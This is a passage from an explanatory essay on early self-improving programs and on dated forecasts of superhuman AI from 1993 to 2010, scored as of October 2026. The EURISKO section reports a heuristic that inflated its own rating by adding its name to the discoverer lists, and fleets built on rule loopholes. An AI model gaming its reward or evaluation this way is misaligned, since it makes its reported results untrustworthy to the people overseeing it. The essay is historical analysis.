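| Good (1965) | It is "more probable than not" that people will build an ultraintelligent machine this century | 2000 | Missed |
| Minsky (1967) | "Within a generation", few "compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" | About 1997 | Missed |

The chess prediction came true 30 years late, if IBM's Deep Blue counts as champion for beating Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997. The music prediction doesn't specify which critics or how many, and Simon already knew a competent judge who found a computer's compositions interesting. Good's forecast counts less against him than Simon's and Minsky's do against them, because he claimed only that his was more likely than not to come true.

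### Friedberg's random instructions

In the summer of 1957 Richard Friedberg, a young mathematician, tried to make a computer write its own programs at IBM's research centre in Poughkeepsie. He argued that people must either describe an activity so exactly that a machine can follow the description, or build a machine that can manage without one. According to The Harvard Crimson, he used an IBM 704 to simulate an imaginary computer called Herman, connected to a "Teacher" and a "Learner". Herman's program had 64 places for instructions. The method went roughly as follows:

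1. The Teacher gave Herman some data, ran its program and checked whether the answer was right.
2. The Learner kept a record of how often each instruction had been part of a successful run.
3. For each place in the program, the Learner compared alternative instructions and favoured the one with the better record. From time to time it tried a new one at random.

Friedberg reported "limited success". Herman learned a few extremely simple tasks, such as copying a single binary digit from one place to another, but Minsky judged in 1960 that this had taken about 1,000 times longer than trying complete random programs one after another would have.

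The method did badly because the Teacher gave no credit for partial answers. If a task needs one particular instruction in place 5 and another in place 9, a program with only the first still fails, so the Learner marks that instruction down and may replace it. It also credits unrelated instructions that happen to be present during a success. The number of failures grows quickly as tasks get harder. If two jobs each take 300,000 failures to learn and the machine scores only when it does both correctly, it may need about 90 billion failures to learn them together.

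In *A Learning Machine* (1959), Friedberg, Dunham and North compared runs with and without the scoring of instructions and concluded that scoring could help. Minsky objected that the improved versions still did no better than chance and so did not show that the learning worked.

The system as a whole modified its own program, but the Learner never changed, so solving a hundred tasks would not have made the next one any easier.

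### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel of IBM chose checkers because its simple rules let him concentrate on learning. A computer could not play perfectly by brute force, since exploring every line of play would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, which would take about 10²¹ centuries at three billion choices a second.

Samuel's program looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a weighted sum of features such as freedom of movement and control of the centre. It then used the results of this search to correct the weights. Suppose the formula gives the current position 7 points, from a movement value of 3 with a weight of 2 and a centre value of 1 with a weight of 1, but looking ahead suggests that the position is worth only 4. The program then lowers the weights of both features because they made the score too high. Samuel kept the weight for having more pieces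 fixed, which kept the program playing to win.

After eight to ten hours of play, Samuel's checkers program could beat him, whereas Friedberg's machine never surpassed its author at any task. As it learned, the program could replace a useless feature with another, but only from a list of 38 that Samuel had written. He conceded that he had no satisfactory way to make it invent its own.

### Lenat's AM and EURISKO

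In the mid-1970s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote AM, a program that looked for interesting mathematical concepts. *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on AM's successor, explains that AM stored each concept with a short piece of Lisp code that tested whether something was an example of it. To generalise "a set whose members are all sets", AM could replace "set" with "list" in the code, which defined a list whose members are all lists. It then looked for examples of the new concept. AM used 243 hand-written rules of thumb, or heuristics, to choose what to explore and keep.

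AM started with sets and reached numbers and some arithmetic. It worked because Lisp and mathematics are closely related, so a small change to a short Lisp definition often produced another sensible concept. As AM built new concepts on old ones, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and random changes rarely produced sensible concepts. AM could add concepts but not heuristics, and Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* describes its inability to find new heuristics for the fields it uncovered as its main limitation.

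Lenat began planning EURISKO in 1976 to remove that limitation by treating heuristics as concepts that other heuristics could change. For years the results were terrible. Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, some more than a page of code, and changing them was like changing AM's half-page definitions. Lenat gradually split these parts into dozens of smaller fields with specific purposes, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Changes then began to yield useful heuristics.

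EURISKO once generalised a heuristic by replacing AND with OR in the test that decided whether it might be relevant. The new version passed the test more often but was never actually relevant. EURISKO deleted it and generated several rules that would have prevented the mistake. After trying them out, it kept at least one, a rule against replacing AND with OR in such tests.

EURISKO's self-modification also went wrong in ways that Samuel's program could not. One new heuristic quickly earned almost the highest possible rating because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Another was a rule to delete every heuristic that the machine had created, and it happened to be among the first that EURISKO deleted. Lenat eventually prevented the program from changing a small part of its code. He had wanted EURISKO to improve the code that controlled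 it, but reported that this "has always resulted in bugs".

### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success was in a wargame, the Trillion Credit Squadron version of *Traveller*. Players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than 100 pages of rules. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand and gave the program a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated battles against earlier versions of it and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules.

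The game's designers had modelled it on a computer and concluded that about 20 huge ships were best, and most players brought something similar to the 1981 national tournament. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small missiles. In a typical battle the numbers changed like this:

| After exchange of fire | EURISKO's ships | Opponent's ships |
|---|---|---|
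| Start | 96 | 20 |
| 1 | 81 | 15 |
| 2 | 70 | 11 |
| 4 | 46 | 1 |
| 5 | Not reported | 0 |

The fleet won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules to remove the weaknesses it had exploited, and a new EURISKO fleet of fast, unarmoured ships won again in 1982.

Many of the discoveries were loopholes. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat admitted that these designs might be of little use to a real navy.

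Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory and EURISKO 40%. He reviewed the runs after about every 12 hours of machine time, removing heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding those he understood and liked. Over the 1,300 hours he reported, that would be about 100 reviews. He also won the last battle of 1981 partly by argument, pointing out to his opponent that EURISKO could hide behind a ship too nimble to hit while repairing its other ships. The 60/40 split is an estimate, because he did not run the program unsupervised for comparison, but he thought that neither he nor EURISKO could have won alone.

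### Why the gains ran out

EURISKO did best in fields that people had hardly explored and that a computer could simulate. Lenat's other good example of such a field was the design of three-dimensional computer chips. In elementary mathematics, EURISKO ran for about 500 hours and produced some 1,000 concepts, of which 200 were interesting and 11 were valuable new heuristics. None was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that generations of mathematicians had left little for such shallow methods to find.

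A simulator also limited what the program could discover. Lenat gave the example of a simulator built on Newton's physics, which might let a program rediscover Newton's laws but not Einstein's. Even in the wargame, EURISKO could find only what followed from the rules in its simulation.

Haase (1987) wrote in *Discovery Systems* that AM's promise "was not borne out" and that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a "methodological failure" because researchers had not done follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. Lenat's explanation is therefore plausible but mostly untested, as he acknowledged when he called part of his reasoning circular.

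### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher in Switzerland, proposed a machine that would avoid EURISKO's bad changes by accepting only those it could prove useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. The design has four parts:

1. A problem solver works on the machine's tasks.
2. A set of axioms describes the computer, the machine's own program, its environment and the reward it should maximise.
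3. A proof searcher looks for new code together with a proof that switching to it now would bring more expected reward than continuing to search.
4. When the machine finds such a proof, it makes the change, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

This is the only system in this group designed for full recursive self-improvement, since a better proof searcher could find the next improvement sooner. But the original searcher has to find the first improvement, and proof search faces the same combinatorial explosion that defeated program synthesis from logic. A proof that a change will help for as long as the machine runs would probably be much longer than the proofs needed to derive a short program.

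The proof also has to account for the time the change takes. Suppose new code would save two seconds on each of the machine's 400 remaining tasks, but installing and checking it would take 1,000 seconds. The machine should reject the code because it would save only 800 seconds. For this calculation, the axioms must include reliable facts about how many tasks will arrive and what they will be like, which are hard to state for anything less well defined than a board game.

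Gödel's incompleteness theorems add another limit, because some useful changes may have no proof within the machine's axioms, and the machine could not make them. A consistent system of this kind also cannot prove its own consistency, which makes it hard to justify a successor that relies on the same rules of proof. Nobody is known to have built a full Gödel machine that made a useful change to itself. Unlike EURISKO, which accepted changes on weak evidence and needed Lenat to remove the bad ones, a Gödel machine would need no such supervision, but it might never change itself.

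### Which part of Good's argument the failures test

These systems give little evidence against Good's premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity. An ultraintelligent machine by definition surpasses people at every such activity, but each of these programs could do at most one narrow kind of design. EURISKO is evidence against a stronger assumption, that skill at one kind of design carries over to others. A rule about choosing nearly extreme designs helped with both fleets, but the fleets were for versions of the same game. Lenat reported that the most general methods rarely produced anything useful. For chip design he needed help from a Stanford professor, who soon told him the program was working at the wrong level of detail.

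These systems gave less support to the assumption that improvements compound. AM's discoveries made later ones harder because the definitions became longer. EURISKO partly reversed this by creating new fields for its heuristics, about one for every seven heuristics it found. The resulting shorter pieces of code made further changes easier. That is the closest any of these systems came to recursive self-improvement. But Lenat had started the process by redesigning the heuristics himself, and he did not report whether EURISKO's discoveries came faster as the number of fields grew.

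Good's argument, however, starts with a machine that already designs better than any person, and none of these programs came close. A weak designer may run out of ideas where a strong one would not, so the failures do not settle whether his conditional claim is true. They do count against the date he predicted. They also count against the hope that a modest program could reach human ability by improving itself, though his argument did not depend on that hope. Forecasters revived it in the 1990s under the name of seed AI.

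Human contributions make it harder to tell whether any gains were compounding. In 1962 Good wrote that better computers and programming techniques were accelerating progress on programs, and people were supplying both. A test of recursive self-improvement has to measure that help. If EURISKO had needed 100 of Lenat's reviews for its first winning fleet and only 20 for its second, that would have been some evidence of compounding, though the program also began the second fleet with what it had already learned about the game. Lenat reported one total for machine time and no separate count of reviews for each fleet.

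## Dates given for seed AI and the singularity, 1993 to 2010

Good had said only that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive within the twentieth century. From 1993, several writers gave narrower dates for machines that surpass people, and a few of them drew up plans to build one. They used two main methods. In hardware extrapolation, the forecaster estimates the computing power of a human brain and extends the trend in computer performance until it reaches that level. In project planning, the forecaster designs an AI and estimates how long it will take to build. The hardware forecasters mostly gave dates 20 to 40 years ahead, and the planners gave dates five to ten years ahead. The planners' dates have passed, but most of the hardware forecasters' dates have not.

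### Vinge's window

The best-known date came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, at a symposium sponsored by NASA. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) defined the singularity as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which progress would be so fast that existing ways of predicting the future would fail. He listed four routes: a superhumanly intelligent computer, a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, computer interfaces so close that the user becomes superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain.

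Vinge expected the event within thirty years, that is, by 2023. After mentioning the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years already, he gave actual dates to remove the ambiguity: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." That range is therefore the fairer prediction to judge. In 2003 he still thought it reasonable.

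His confidence came largely from the steady improvement of hardware. At a 1992 workshop he described, most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than generally believed, in which case the computers of the time could be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. At one doubling every 18 months, closing that gap would take about 50 years.

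Vinge also wrote that if the singularity was not coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. Processor clock speeds did stop rising in about 2005, mainly because the chips ran too hot, but manufacturers added more processors and total hardware performance kept growing.

Vinge's dates are clear, but it is harder to judge whether the event has happened. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already "probably max any written intelligence test in existence", and he didn't say when such a pair would count as superhuman. It is easier to judge whether computers alone have got there. As of October 2026, there is no general agreement that a machine has surpassed people across the board, and Vinge's window has more than four years left.

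### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, supplied the estimate of the brain that several others used. In Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". The fuller calculation in Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts from the retina, the part of the nervous system whose work most resembles that of a robot's vision program:

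1. The retina processes about ten images a second, each of about a million points.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 10 × 1,000,000 × 100, or a billion instructions a second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second.

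Moravec then extended the trend in what a given sum would buy and concluded that home computers would reach this power before 2030.

He supported the estimate with chess. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a computer running three trillion instructions a second, one-thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov's brain was one-thirtieth efficient at chess. This is weak support, because he had no independent measurement of Kasparov's efficiency.

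The larger problem with the size comparison is that Moravec underestimated the retina's area. He took the retina to be less than a square centimetre in area and half a millimetre thick, but a human retina covers about 11 square centimetres and is about half that thick. The brain is therefore closer to 5,000 times its size, and the same method gives about 5 trillion instructions a second. On an exponential trend, this factor-of-20 error moves the date by only about six and a half years, since it amounts to between four and five doublings at 18 months each.

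Moravec's dates had moved much further than that since the 1970s. In his 1978 article *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he put the gap between computers and brains at a factor of a million and thought it could close in ten years. He explained the later changes in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

| Period | Operations a second to match the brain | When a computer would have them | Condition |
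|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | In about ten years | A project on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| End of the 1970s | Not stated | In about 20 years | As much effort as the weapons laboratories received |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | About 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 | The trend in cost continues |
| 1990s | 100 trillion | About 2030, for $1,000 | The trend in cost continues |

His estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold over this period. Transistor prices had been falling a hundredfold every decade, so the higher estimate accounts for only about ten years of the delay. Most of the rest arose because he stopped counting on a government crash programme and instead based his date on when ordinary researchers could afford the hardware.

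Moravec attributed the slow progress of AI before 1990 to a lack of computing power. Computers in general had become a hundred thousand times more powerful since 1960, but AI programs still ran at about a million instructions a second because researchers had bought cheaper machines as funding fell. In a published exchange with Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer. If it did, he wrote, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing the rest. Moravec's method has a gap here, since faster machines can be necessary for progress without determining its pace.

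### Bostrom's calculation, step by step

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) made a case for expecting superintelligence by 2033. He defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. His lowest estimate of the hardware required was Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second. For the highest, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10¹⁷.

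The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Reaching 10¹⁴ required a 67-fold increase, or about six doublings. That would take until the end of 2003 if performance doubled every 12 months and until early 2007 if it doubled every 18. Bostrom allowed a little more time and gave 2004 to 2008. For 10¹⁷, which needs 16 doublings, he gave 2015 to 2024.

Both hardware dates were right. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2005, and IBM's Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018. Speeds doubled about every 15 months up to 2005 and over the whole period to 2018, a rate between the two he assumed. He also expected leading AI laboratories to have 10¹⁴ operations a second within ten years of the first supercomputer to reach that speed. In 2016 Nvidia began selling a computer for AI research that reached it, at low numerical precision, for $129,000.

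For the software step, Bostrom guessed that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's learning rules and initial structure well enough for engineers to copy them, though he called this "a wild guess". Neuroscientists did not reach that understanding by then. The big advance in 2012 was instead a network of about 650,000 artificial neurons that won a prominent image-recognition contest. Its makers had trained it with backpropagation, a method that traces errors backwards through a network to correct its connections. Bostrom had written that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well.

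The estimate of the brain's computing power remains untested. Bostrom blamed AI's earlier stagnation on weak hardware and expected this obstacle to disappear once computers matched the brain. If 10¹⁴ was enough, the hardware for human-level AI existed in 2005, yet no such system appeared in the years that followed. Either the brain needs more than Moravec thought, or hardware was not the only obstacle. Part of the explanation, which Moravec had pointed to, is that training a system takes much more computing power than running it. He imagined training robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside them, which would raise the requirement from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ and move the date from 2005 to 2018.

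In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom wrote that he had outlined a case for superintelligence by 2033 without denying the case against, and that he gave that outcome "less than a 50% probability". The postscript is more a clarification than a retraction, but citing his original abstract as a forecast is incomplete without it.

### Kurzweil and Legg

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's estimate. He still expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2019, about ten years earlier than Moravec's date, because he thought the growth rate itself would keep rising. According to a 2014 copy of Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity*, he traced the trend back from integrated circuits through transistors, vacuum tubes and relays to electromechanical machines.

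A graphics card that cost $1,500 in 2020, equivalent to about $1,000 in 1999, did about 3.6 × 10¹³ operations a second in standard 32-bit arithmetic, some 500 times too few. Moravec's lower target was met on time. In January 2025 Nvidia released a card for home computers that did slightly over 10¹⁴ operations a second and cost $2,000, or about $1,000 in 1998 dollars. The two men used the same method, but their predictions fared differently because they used different estimates of the brain's computing power and assumed different growth rates.

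Kurzweil expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, and in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 on it. The rules call for two-hour interviews instead of the five minutes Turing suggested. The bet makes the forecast unusually easy to score, but not until the end of 2029.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil set the date of the singularity at 2045. He estimated that one human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so ten billion brains perform 10²⁶. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s, so a trillion dollars spent on computers each year would buy a billion times the power of all human brains.

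The research group AI Impacts questioned this choice of year in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil had already predicted dramatic events for the early 2030s, and the group could not see why those would not count as a profound transformation. It also pointed out that he compared the hardware produced in one year with all the brains in existence, although this makes little difference if computers last only a few years. The threshold of a billion has no particular justification. With a threshold of a million, the calculation would have looked just as precise but given a date ten doublings earlier.

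Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, formed his forecast after reading Kurzweil's 1999 book and expressed it as probabilities. Around 2010 he thought roughly human-level AI was most likely to arrive in 2025, with an average date of 2028, assuming no catastrophe such as a nuclear war. In a 2011 interview he gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. Those figures made arrival after 2026 more likely than not, so the lack of general agreement that human-level AI has arrived is very weak evidence against his forecast.

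### Plans to build a seed AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who began writing about the singularity in his teens, expected a machine to bring it about by improving itself. In 1996 he argued that if computers double in speed every two years while people design them, the next doubling will take one year once AIs that are twice as fast do the work, the one after that will take six months, and so on. Including the first two years, the total never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are.

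The argument fails if part of each cycle cannot speed up. Suppose building and testing the chips takes six months of the original two years, however fast the designers think. Ten doublings then take about eight years instead of nearly four. Each later doubling takes at least six months, so progress is fast but does not become infinite in a finite time.

By 2000 Yudkowsky had moved from argument to planning. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, proposed building a seed AI that would start out less intelligent than a person. The steps ran roughly as follows:

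1. Write a programming language, Flare, suited to AI.
2. Develop Aicore, an AI architecture, as open-source software that volunteers could improve.
3. Use it to debug programs and cut the cost of software, so that companies would invest in it.
4. Run the final self-improving program on rented supercomputers.

His target date was 2010, preferably 2005. In the announcement of *The Plan to Singularity* he added the condition "Assuming we get started soon". The target was a deadline, which he said was not the most likely date. He set it because he feared that nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) would lead to a war that destroyed humanity. Without any special effort, he expected AI in about 2020. The deadline depended on his forecast of a 95% chance of nanotechnology between 2002 and 2020, but molecular manufacturing of the kind he feared did not arrive. By the measure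 described in the first section, that forecast scores 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1.

Yudkowsky estimated that $100,000 would start the work and $300,000 would keep it going for three years, enough for two programmers. He admitted that two programmers were unlikely to bring about the singularity and counted on rich donors and volunteers to join later. In an online comment from about that time, he said he would have a reasonable chance of succeeding by 2005 if someone gave him $100 million a year. He never received that funding, so the missed dates do not show what it would have achieved.

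Yudkowsky's technical confidence came partly from Lenat's EURISKO, which he considered the only real attempt to design a whole mind. He wrote that "it did pretty well", although its gains had run out and it had depended on Lenat's supervision. But he expected to revise his ideas, and predicted that people would "look back on that in five years and laugh".

Within months, after he and others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000, he added a note that much of the plan was obsolete. The Institute dropped the open-source approach and the plan for a new industry. It intended to have a small private team build the seed AI, and hoped to finish in about 2008.

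Yudkowsky (2001), in *What's in store for 2008?*, explained why he had moved his dates earlier. He now thought he knew how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed by three or four orders of magnitude, reasoning that the brain uses so many neurons at once only because each is slow, firing about 200 times a second. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that cut alone makes a date based on hardware 15 to 20 years earlier. His range now ended in 2020, and he called 2025 "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity".

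These dates depended on parts that did not yet exist. The first goal for the seed AI in *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) was for its parts to work in isolation, and the second was for them to work together to produce one thought that the designers had arranged in advance. Plans based on a design tend to underestimate how hard the second goal is. If a system has ten parts and each independently has a 90% chance of working as intended, there is a 35% chance that all ten work, before anyone tests the 45 possible pairs. Such plans also cannot allow time for a part that nobody yet knows is necessary.

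Yudkowsky later disowned this work, telling readers to regard anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. The Singularity Institute came to describe its purpose as making sure that advanced machine intelligence benefits society, and gave no date for building it.

Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, argued in 2006 that a beneficial singularity was possible within ten years if people really tried. He then led OpenCog, an open-source project that combined several existing methods. The mailing-list message *When I asked Linas Vepstas, one of the original developers of OpenCog* describes a vision system that read handwritten digits, a learner that evolved simple programs, and a rule-based language model, all connected by a shared store of knowledge. Early progress was rapid and produced chatbots and virtual worlds for training. OpenCog's 2011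 timeline set out stages of child-like development leading to "full-on human level AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in 2019–2021, which did not happen.

### Verdicts as of October 2026

The first table covers forecasts based mainly on trends in computing. Where a forecaster predicted both the hardware and the intelligence, each prediction has its own row.

| Forecaster | Event | Window | Verdict |
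|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Intelligence greater than human | 2005–2030 | Still open |
| Moravec, 1998 | Home computers with 10¹⁴ instructions a second | Before 2030 | Met in 2025, if a graphics card's operations count |
| Moravec, 1998 | Machines that match any person on any subject | About 2048 | Still open |
| Bostrom, 1998 | A supercomputer with 10¹⁴ operations a second | 2004–2008 | Met in 2005 |
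| Bostrom, 1998 | A supercomputer with 10¹⁷ operations a second | 2015–2024 | Met in 2018 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Enough neuroscience to copy the brain's methods | About 2012 | Missed |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superintelligence | By 2033 | Still open, at under 50% by his 2008 estimate |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | A $1,000 computer that matches the brain | 2019 | Missed, by a factor of about 500 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | A computer that passes the Turing test | 2029 | Still open |
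| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | Still open |
| Legg, about 2010 | Roughly human-level AI | 50% by 2028 | Still open |

The second table covers plans with near-term target dates, along with the dates for AI and nanotechnology that Yudkowsky used in his own planning. A plan is marked "missed" if the project did not meet its goal by the date, whether or not the plan's author thought that date the most likely one.

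| Forecaster | Event | Window | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | A finished seed AI | 2010, preferably 2005 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | AI without special effort | About 2020 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | Nanotechnology, with a probability of 95% | 2002–2020 | Missed |
| Singularity Institute, about 2001 | A finished seed AI | About 2008 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | The singularity | By 2020 | Missed |
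| Goertzel, 2006 | A beneficial singularity, if people really try | 2016 | Unscoreable, because nothing defines enough effort |
| OpenCog, 2011 | Human-level AI | 2019–2021 | Missed |

The hardware forecasters did better partly because they made predictions about both hardware and intelligence, and the hardware predictions, which were easier, came true. Their predictions about intelligence are still unresolved, mainly because they chose later dates.

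### Studies of the record

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute published the first systematic study of such forecasts. Their colleagues had collected 257 predictions about AI, from the 1950s onwards, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of these to a single median date and reported that:

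- The dates disagreed so widely that most of them had to be wrong.
- Over a third put AI 15 to 25 years after the forecast, and older forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern.
- Experts and non-experts gave similar dates.
- Forecasters did not tend to choose a date just before the end of their own expected lifetimes.

The last result contradicted the popular suspicion that people predict technology that could save them from death will arrive just in time for them to benefit. The forecasters in this section also show no clear pattern. Legg will be about 55 at his even-odds date and Yudkowsky was 31 at his target date, but Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045. Vinge died in 2024, six years before the end of his predicted window.

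AI Impacts later found a mistake in the comparison of experts with non-experts. The dataset had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column recording how people reached their predictions, where one option was "expert authority". That label could apply to an expert relying on intuition or a non-expert quoting an expert, but not to an expert who used a model. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, so the study does not show that experts and non-experts give the same dates. Even if they did, that alone would not show that the experts knew nothing, since both groups could have been right.

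AI Impacts also edited and reanalysed the dataset. It found that people working on general AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, and that people who made public predictions gave earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys. A collection of public statements therefore probably makes researchers as a whole look more optimistic than they were. The finding about lifetimes still held, because the correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for AI was almost exactly zero.

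In 2014 Armstrong and Sotala, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, followed up with case studies, including the Dartmouth proposal and Kurzweil's 1999 book. Volunteers assessed the book's predictions for 2009, most of which were about everyday technology. They judged about 42% "true" or "weakly true", and about the same share "false" or "weakly false". Kurzweil had rated 86% of his own predictions correct. The gap shows how much a score can depend on who interprets loosely worded forecasts. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that forecasts based on explicit models are more useful than unsupported expert judgement. The hardware calculations fit that conclusion, because readers can find the faulty step in them, which they can't do with a date given without reasoning.

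In 2016 Luke Muehlhauser, then at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, examined what people should learn from past AI forecasts. He found that the optimism of 1956 to 1973 was real but that later writers often exaggerate it. After about 1973 few experts publicly expected human-level AI in the medium term, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. There was therefore one main period of failed expert optimism about general AI.

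He also pointed out that about 70% of the collected forecasts came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Most of the forecasters in this section belong to the second group, and their forecasts depended on one another. Bostrom took his lower figure for the brain from Moravec, most of the workshop participants Vinge cited agreed with Moravec's estimate, and Legg formed his view after reading Kurzweil. Their forecasts should therefore count as far fewer independent forecasts than the total. If the comparison between the retina and the brain is misleading, it undermines Moravec's date, Bostrom's earlier date and part of Vinge's reasoning.

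## Whether the past record should lower confidence in current AI coding forecasts

Muehlhauser asked how much old forecasts of human-level AI should count against new ones. Programmers now ask the same question about forecasts that AI will soon do their work, and most who bring up the history cite it as a reason to doubt the new forecasts.

People who cite the past record against current forecasts are usually answering Matt Welsh, a computer scientist who had held senior engineering jobs at Google and Apple. In his January 2023 essay "The End of Programming", published in Communications of the ACM, he wrote that "Programming will be obsolete". *On Program Synthesis and Large Language Models*, a later reply in the same magazine, quotes the sentence in full context. Welsh expected trained AI systems to replace most software, and AI to generate the simple programs that remained. A February 2023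 news article, *Coding Sucks Anyway Matt Welsh on the End of Programming*, reported that he thought programming was "on the cusp" of passing from people to robots. That phrase sets no date, so the forecast cannot be scored.

### The discounting argument

Slashdot's *Analyst Mocks the Idea That It's 'The End of Programming' Again* summarises an early answer by the technology writer Joe McKendrick. He listed ten developments, from CASE tools and 4GLs to cloud services and low-code, that in theory reduced developers' work and threatened their jobs, but wrote that developers were busier than ever.

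Mohammadi and colleagues, writing in a journal, compared the sceptic to the grandmother in a Norman Rockwell painting of a family outing, who wears the same expression on the way home as on the way there. They wrote that her scepticism had so far been "the more rational attitude". Feng, Damevski and Santos (2026), in *You Can't Open an LLM With a Screwdriver*, a paper based on a single panel discussion, likewise deny that the current moment is the first of its kind. They argue that each new layer of abstraction moves the difficulty elsewhere.

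The argument has four premises:

1. Earlier forecasts that a technology would replace programmers form a reference class, a set of past cases that gives a starting probability for a new one.
2. Most of those forecasts failed.
3. Current forecasts about AI coding belong to the same class.
4. Nothing known about current AI systems outweighs the record.

Few sceptics defend the last premise confidently. Mohammadi and colleagues left it open because some leading universities had already changed how they taught programming. They added that success with small classroom programs might not carry over to industry.

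### Choosing the past cases

The first premise depends heavily on who draws up the list. McKendrick listed ten cases. Schwab described about four earlier waves: COBOL, CASE tools, visual tools such as Visual Basic, and the web frameworks and low-code platforms that followed. Mohammadi and colleagues included the 1990s movement to build programs from reusable parts, for which government agencies set up free software libraries that hardly anyone used. Some entries are weak, such as McKendrick's inclusion of microservices. These are a way of dividing a large program into small ones, and it is hard to find anyone who seriously expected them to make programmers unnecessary.

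People also tend to choose cases after they know how they turned out. *On Program Synthesis and Large Language Models* notes that nobody hailed tools for generating compilers as the end of programming. Those tools worked, but a list of famous promises leaves them out. IBM forecast in 1954 that FORTRAN would nearly eliminate coding and debugging. The same article counts this forecast as a plain failure, although the part about coding came true.

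That mistake matters for the second premise, because many of the tools did what their makers had specified, while separate claims about jobs failed. Those claims were mostly slogans. Among the well-known ones, only Simon's and Yourdon's had anything like a date, and Yourdon's was mainly about foreign competition. That leaves Simon's as nearly the only dated forecast that automation would end the occupation.

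Sceptics have also been wrong. *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Nick Baumann, a product manager at the coding-agent company Cline, warned programmers against dismissing AI tools the way an earlier generation had dismissed FORTRAN. Dijkstra's prediction that natural-language programming would fail is another example. If past errors lower confidence in optimistic forecasts, they should also lower confidence in sceptical ones, at least about what a tool can do.

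Sellers' incentives, however, are a reason to discount current forecasts. Hopper, Backus and the CASE vendors were all promoting systems that they or their employers had built. Welsh had founded a company, Fixie.ai, to prove his theory, and today's AI laboratories sell the models they make forecasts about. Suppose a seller would make a bold forecast 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Hearing the forecast then raises the odds that it is true by a factor of only 1.5. Some sceptics also have products to sell. Tim O'Reilly, who told the magazine that every earlier wave ended with more programmers than before, runs a company that publishes programming books, and Schwab is a consultant to software teams.

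### From six failures to a probability

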